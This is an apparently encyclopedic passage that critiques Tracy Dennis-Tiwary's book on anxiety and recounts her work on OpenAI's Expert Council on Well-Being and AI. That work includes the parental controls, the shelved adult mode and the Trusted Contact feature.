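The 2018 essay treated anxiety as a public health crisis, but in *Future Tense* Dennis-Tiwary writes that "the problem isn't that we feel too anxious" but that people have not learned how to be anxious. In her account, fear responds to a danger that is present and certain, such as a snake about to bite. Anxiety comes from imagining a danger that is uncertain and in the future, such as a snake that might be in the woods on tomorrow's walk. Anxious people still believe things could go well, so the feeling pushes them to prepare.

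Anxiety works only if it is unpleasant. Someone who has felt uneasy for days might trace the feeling to her acid reflux, make a doctor's appointment and feel better at once. The relief rewards her for acting, which psychologists call negative reinforcement. If she believes instead that anxiety is a malfunction, she will try to suppress it, learn nothing from it and become anxious about being anxious. Dennis-Tiwary blames mental health professionals for spreading that belief and points out that debilitating anxiety kept rising despite new therapies, self-help books and drugs.

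That last point is weak. Treatments can work well for the people who get them while the overall rate rises, because many people go untreated or because something else is pushing the rate up. The claim that avoidance makes anxiety worse has better support. Exposure therapy, a standard treatment for anxiety disorders, works by having people face what they avoid. But the studies she highlights do not test whether thinking of anxiety as a disease causes people to avoid it.

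Her favorite experiment is a 2013 study by Jeremy Jamieson and colleagues, which she described in the WBUR radio segment *Why some anxiety is good, even though it feels bad* (2023). People with social anxiety disorder had to give an unprepared speech to a panel of judges. Beforehand, the researchers told half of them that a racing heart is the body getting ready to perform. By her account, those people spoke more confidently, said "um" less often, and had healthier cardiovascular responses. The result is encouraging evidence for reappraisal, a form of emotion regulation. It does not show that anxiety itself is useful, because the experiment changed what people believed about their anxiety and did not compare anxious speakers with calm ones.

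Her evidence on social connection has a similar gap. Dennis-Tiwary argues that anxiety makes people seek company because it raises oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. In a 2006 experiment, people waiting in a brain scanner for an electric shock showed less activity in stress-related areas when they held a loved one's hand. Company evidently soothed their anxiety, but the experiment doesn't show that anxiety makes people seek company. Her own example of an anxiety disorder is Kabir, a 15-year-old who stopped going to parties and swim meets and broke off his friendships. Avoiding them presumably brought relief too. Negative reinforcement can teach a person to call the doctor or to stay in bed, so it cannot by itself show that anxiety is good for us.

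The reviewer in Learning and the Brain's *Future Tense by Tracy Dennis-Tiwary*, who has managed anxiety for many years, called the book "incredibly useful." But praise for anxiety may make light of disabling disorders. The publisher's description, reproduced in Still North Books' *Future Tense*, raises this concern by calling anxiety "a gift rather than a curse" and promising that the book's new way of thinking can alleviate even anxiety disorders.

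A listener on the WBUR program raised the objection from her own experience. Anxiety had driven her to do well in college, and as an adult she was diagnosed with obsessive-compulsive disorder. She understood why others might point to her success but said the internal struggle was "not worth it."

Dennis-Tiwary responds by distinguishing the emotion of anxiety from anxiety disorders. On the same program she said that the benefits she describes apply mostly to moderate anxiety. In the book she calls the symptoms of anxiety disorders "worse than useless" and says that people who have them can benefit from treatment. In her view, anxiety is a disorder when a person's way of coping with it disrupts work, relationships or health, regardless of how strong the feeling is. Kabir's anxiety met this definition because he could no longer go to school or keep friends.

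This answers the charge that she ignores disabling anxiety, but it makes her main claim hard to test. Keltner and Newman quote a line from the book saying that nothing is wrong with the emotion itself and that people's way of coping with it is "broken". If every good result is attributed to anxiety and every bad one to poor coping, no amount of harm could show that anxiety is less useful than she thinks. The distinction also fits the WBUR listener poorly, because she coped well enough to succeed in college and was complaining about how the anxiety felt.

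## Advising OpenAI on well-being

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI named Dennis-Tiwary to its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of eight outside experts who advise the company on how its products affect people's emotions and mental health. The council cannot make decisions for OpenAI. Its best-known advice came in January 2026, when its members unanimously opposed a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Very little is public about Dennis-Tiwary's own part in the council's work.

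### How the council began

OpenAI was under pressure at the time over the safety of its young users. A family had sued the company, blaming ChatGPT for their teenage son's suicide. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into how chatbots from several companies could harm children and teenagers, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI forms expert council to bolster safety measures after FTC inquiry*.

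The company had started talking to outside experts earlier that year. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on September 2, describes a council already taking shape. The October announcement, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), describes a looser process in which staff consulted many of the experts informally, for example while building parental controls, and then looked for more people in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction when they made the council official.

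Neither post identifies the early advisers. Dennis-Tiwary may have been one of them, or OpenAI may have found her in its later search, which included psychologists. When she began advising affects whether she can take credit for the parental controls, which OpenAI launched in late September, before the council had met.

It is unclear how OpenAI chose Dennis-Tiwary. Georgia Tech's *Professor to Advise OpenAI on Improving Well-Being Through ChatGPT* (2025) reports that OpenAI invited another adviser, the computer scientist Munmun De Choudhury, for her expertise on how digital resources affect young people's mental health. Dennis-Tiwary probably received a similar invitation. OpenAI describes her as a maker of digital games for mental health who studies technology and emotional well-being, and it mentions her position at Arcade Therapeutics. Her best-known research on technology is about phones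 and attention-training games, so she brings general knowledge of anxiety and emotion to the role more than experience studying chatbots.

OpenAI's two posts do not mention pay. In *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, Belanger (2025) writes that OpenAI "hired" the experts, but she reports no fee or contract and may have used the word loosely. Payment could affect the members' independence, since a paid adviser has a reason to be lenient with the company.

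### What the council does

OpenAI asks the council's members to give advice, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI for people of any age. In September, it said they would also help it measure well-being, set priorities and design future safeguards. The council advises OpenAI's policy team, according to a *New York Times* report summarized by Georgia Tech.

The members first met in person in the week before the announcement. They heard about OpenAI's current work and met the teams they would advise. OpenAI promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings on subjects such as how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations and what limits would best protect users. Some early discussions were about what well-being is and how ChatGPT might improve people's lives. Belanger took this as a sign that OpenAI was more interested in the benefits of its products than in guardrails,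 though one introductory meeting is limited evidence for that.

The parental controls are the clearest early example of members' influence. They let parents link their account to that of a child aged 13 or over, turn off features such as ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress in the child. OpenAI consulted individual members about which controls to build first and how to alert parents. It credits them with shaping the tone of the alerts, which it wanted to feel caring and respectful to both the teenager and the family. This advice was useful, but it concerned how to carry out a decision OpenAI had already made.

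OpenAI wrote in September that it "remains accountable for the choices we make," and it repeated the point in October. This is right, since outside advisers should not take the blame for a company's product, but it also leaves OpenAI free to ignore them. Neither post commits the company to publishing the council's advice or explaining why it rejected any, so outsiders learn what the council said only if OpenAI mentions it or a journalist finds out.

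The council is also only one of OpenAI's sources of advice. A separate Global Physician Network had more than 250 doctors in September 2025, over 90 of whom had contributed to research on how the company's models should behave in mental health situations. Clinicians and researchers from this network help write policies for the models and test ChatGPT's responses. The council advises on the broader approach, so Dennis-Tiwary may have little influence on what ChatGPT tells a distressed user.

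### The members and the missing specialist

Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* names all eight original members. Besides Dennis-Tiwary and De Choudhury, they were:

- David Bickham, research director of the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, who studies young people's use of social media
- Mathilde Cerioli, chief scientist of everyone.AI, a nonprofit concerned with AI and children
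- Sara Johansen, who founded Stanford's Digital Mental Health Clinic
- David Mohr of Northwestern University, who studies how technology can help to treat depression and anxiety
- Andrew Przybylski, the Oxford researcher who has criticized Jonathan Haidt's case against smartphones
- Robert Ross, a former pediatrician who ran a large health foundation in California

OpenAI's council included both people who had questioned claims that technology harms mental health and people who had openly worried about chatbots. Przybylski co-wrote a 2023 study disputing that internet access had broadly harmed mental health, and Dennis-Tiwary had argued that phones were not the root of teenagers' anxiety. Their selection might suggest that OpenAI favored people unlikely to blame technology for mental health problems. But Belanger quotes Mohr's 2024 warning that there were "still too many ways it can go off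 the rails" if an AI acted as a therapist, and Cerioli had suggested that children whose earliest social contacts are with "endlessly accommodating" machines might grow up unable to handle contradiction. What the council did three months later is also evidence against that suspicion.

Belanger's main criticism is that OpenAI appointed no specialist in suicide prevention. The council originated when a teenager's suicide was the company's most serious public problem, and in September dozens of suicide prevention experts had urged OpenAI to consult people who knew what works. De Choudhury was probably the closest to such a specialist, having studied the use of language models in mental health in 2023, partly funded by the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention. She noted in the study that therapy chatbots could then detect suicidal behavior only about half the time.

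The gap matters because alerting parents requires judging risk as well as using a kind tone. OpenAI has told parents that they will not always get an alert when a teenager expresses an intent to self-harm and ChatGPT directs the teenager to outside help. Deciding when to tell a parent is difficult because an alert could save a child's life, but the prospect of one could also stop a child from confiding in anyone. A specialist in suicide prevention would know the evidence on that choice better than a psychologist who studies anxiety. OpenAI does have access to relevant expertise, since its physician network includes psychiatrists and the clinicians working with it cover crisis intervention, but that doesn't give the council a specialist of its own when it discusses the company's broader approach.

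### Her own statements on AI

Belanger quotes three remarks Dennis-Tiwary made about AI before the council's launch. In 2024 she wrote that using "this highly unreliable and inaccurate technology" among children and other vulnerable people was "of immense ethical concern." But she said "social AI" (systems people talk to for company or support) might be useful for some neurodivergent people, such as those with autism. She has also written that "above all, AI must support the bedrock of human well-being, social connection."

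In the third remark, from September 2025, she told *Wired* that the term "AI psychosis" was "very unhelpful" in most nonclinical cases. People use the term for delusions and other mental health problems that seem to begin or get worse during long conversations with a chatbot. This does not mean she thinks the problems are imaginary. Her objection to the label resembles her complaint in *Future Tense* that people treat ordinary anxiety as a disease, although her reasons may have been different.

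The 2024 warning is surprisingly strong for someone who would soon advise the maker of the most popular chatbot. But a person who thinks a technology is dangerous for children may still want a say in how a company builds it. She may also have changed her mind as the models improved. These three remarks are too few to tell, and she may have said more in her column or in interviews.

Her earlier work suggests further concerns, but these are inferences and should not be attributed to her. If anxious teenagers use phones to escape what they fear, a chatbot that is always available and always agreeable could be an even better escape. A boy who uses ChatGPT to rehearse a difficult conversation with a friend might then find it easier to have, or he might keep rehearsing and never have it. Her account of anxiety is a reason to encourage the first use and discourage the second, but it doesn't show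 which is more common.

### The dispute over adult mode

In October 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He had not warned his employees. The timing frustrated people inside the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a report in the *Wall Street Journal*. Altman defended the plan by writing that "we are not the elected moral police of the world." He also suggested that it would help growth and revenue.

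OpenAI briefed the council on the plan, known as adult mode, in January 2026. The members unanimously objected because they thought that erotic conversations could foster unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and that minors would inevitably get around the age checks. One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach." Neither The Decoder nor Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* names that member, and there is no evidence that it was Dennis-Tiwary. She presumably shared the unanimous objection, but nothing more can be concluded about her own position.

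The objection did not change OpenAI's plans at the time. The company had already told the council it meant to go ahead despite their concerns.

Data on OpenAI's age checks supported the council's worry about minors. The company estimates users' ages with software, which at times had classed about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder puts the number of underage users at about 100 million a week. If the 12% error rate held for all of them, about 12 million minors could have reached the erotic version in a single week without trying to get around the check. At a 1% error rate, the figure would be about one million.

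There was less hard evidence for the worry about emotional dependence. The suicides show that some users had formed intense attachments to ChatGPT, but not how often this happens or whether erotic conversation would make it more likely. OpenAI's own employees also warned of compulsive use, a drift toward more extreme content, and users giving up real relationships. OpenAI planned to limit the first version to erotic text, without images, voice or video. This might have reduced some risks but would have done little to prevent attachment, which can form through text alone.

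In early March OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode, which it had planned for the first quarter of the year. It said that it still intended to release the feature but wanted to work on other products first, and that internal concerns and technical problems had contributed to the delay. Later that month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the project indefinitely. According to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), the company said it wanted long-term research on how intimate chats with AI affect users and society, because hard data were lacking. As of late March, the project had no return date and might not return at all.

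The stated reason is close to the council's first objection, but the council may not have been what stopped the project. OpenAI kept going for about two months after hearing the objection. Investor criticism and employee resistance were reportedly decisive (heise online, *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*). The Next Web (2026) reports that engineers also struggled to get explicit material reliably from models built to avoid it. When they used data with sexual content, the models also produced illegal scenarios, including incest, that were hard to filter out. The council's warning may have strengthened the position of employees who already had doubts, but it is hard to say more without an account from someone who took part in the decision.

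### Alerts to trusted contacts

In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI said it was also working closely with experts from the council and the physician network on a safety feature that would let adult users choose someone to be notified if they might need support. The company began releasing the feature on May 7.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets a user name one adult, such as a friend or relative, as a trusted contact. That person has a week to accept. If automated monitoring then detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, ideally within an hour. If they agree the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm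 came up in a worrying way and encouraging them to check in. The message contains no part of the conversation, and either person can end the arrangement at any time.

Human review should prevent some false alarms, and telling the user first gives them a chance to reach out on their own. But the feature protects only people who set it up in advance and have someone to name. The loneliest users, who may depend on ChatGPT the most, are the least likely to have such a person. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include figures on how often the system misses a real crisis, which are needed to judge the feature.

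It is hard to tell how much the council contributed to the design. OpenAI writes that the council informed the work, along with more than 260 physicians and the American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for psychologists in the United States. OpenAI also took guidance from organizations that specialize in suicide prevention, which partly answers Belanger's criticism. It quotes one council member, De Choudhury, in support of the feature. The feature's emphasis on human contact fits what Dennis-Tiwary has written about social connection, but most psychologists would agree with her on that, so it isn't evidence that she influenced the design.

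### Two departures

By June 16, 2026, the list of members in OpenAI's announcement had shrunk from eight to six and no longer included Johansen and Przybylski. The page still carried its original date and had no note about the change.

Johansen probably left to work for the company. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026), published on August 6, identifies her as OpenAI's head of mental health and well-being product policy, but does not mention when she took the job or her time on the council. Why Przybylski left is unclear. Engadget describes the council that objected in January as a group of eight. If that count was current rather than carried over from October, both Johansen and Przybylski left between January and June.

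Dennis-Tiwary was still on the list in June. OpenAI had removed two other names by then, so this is reasonably good evidence that she was still a member eight months after her appointment.
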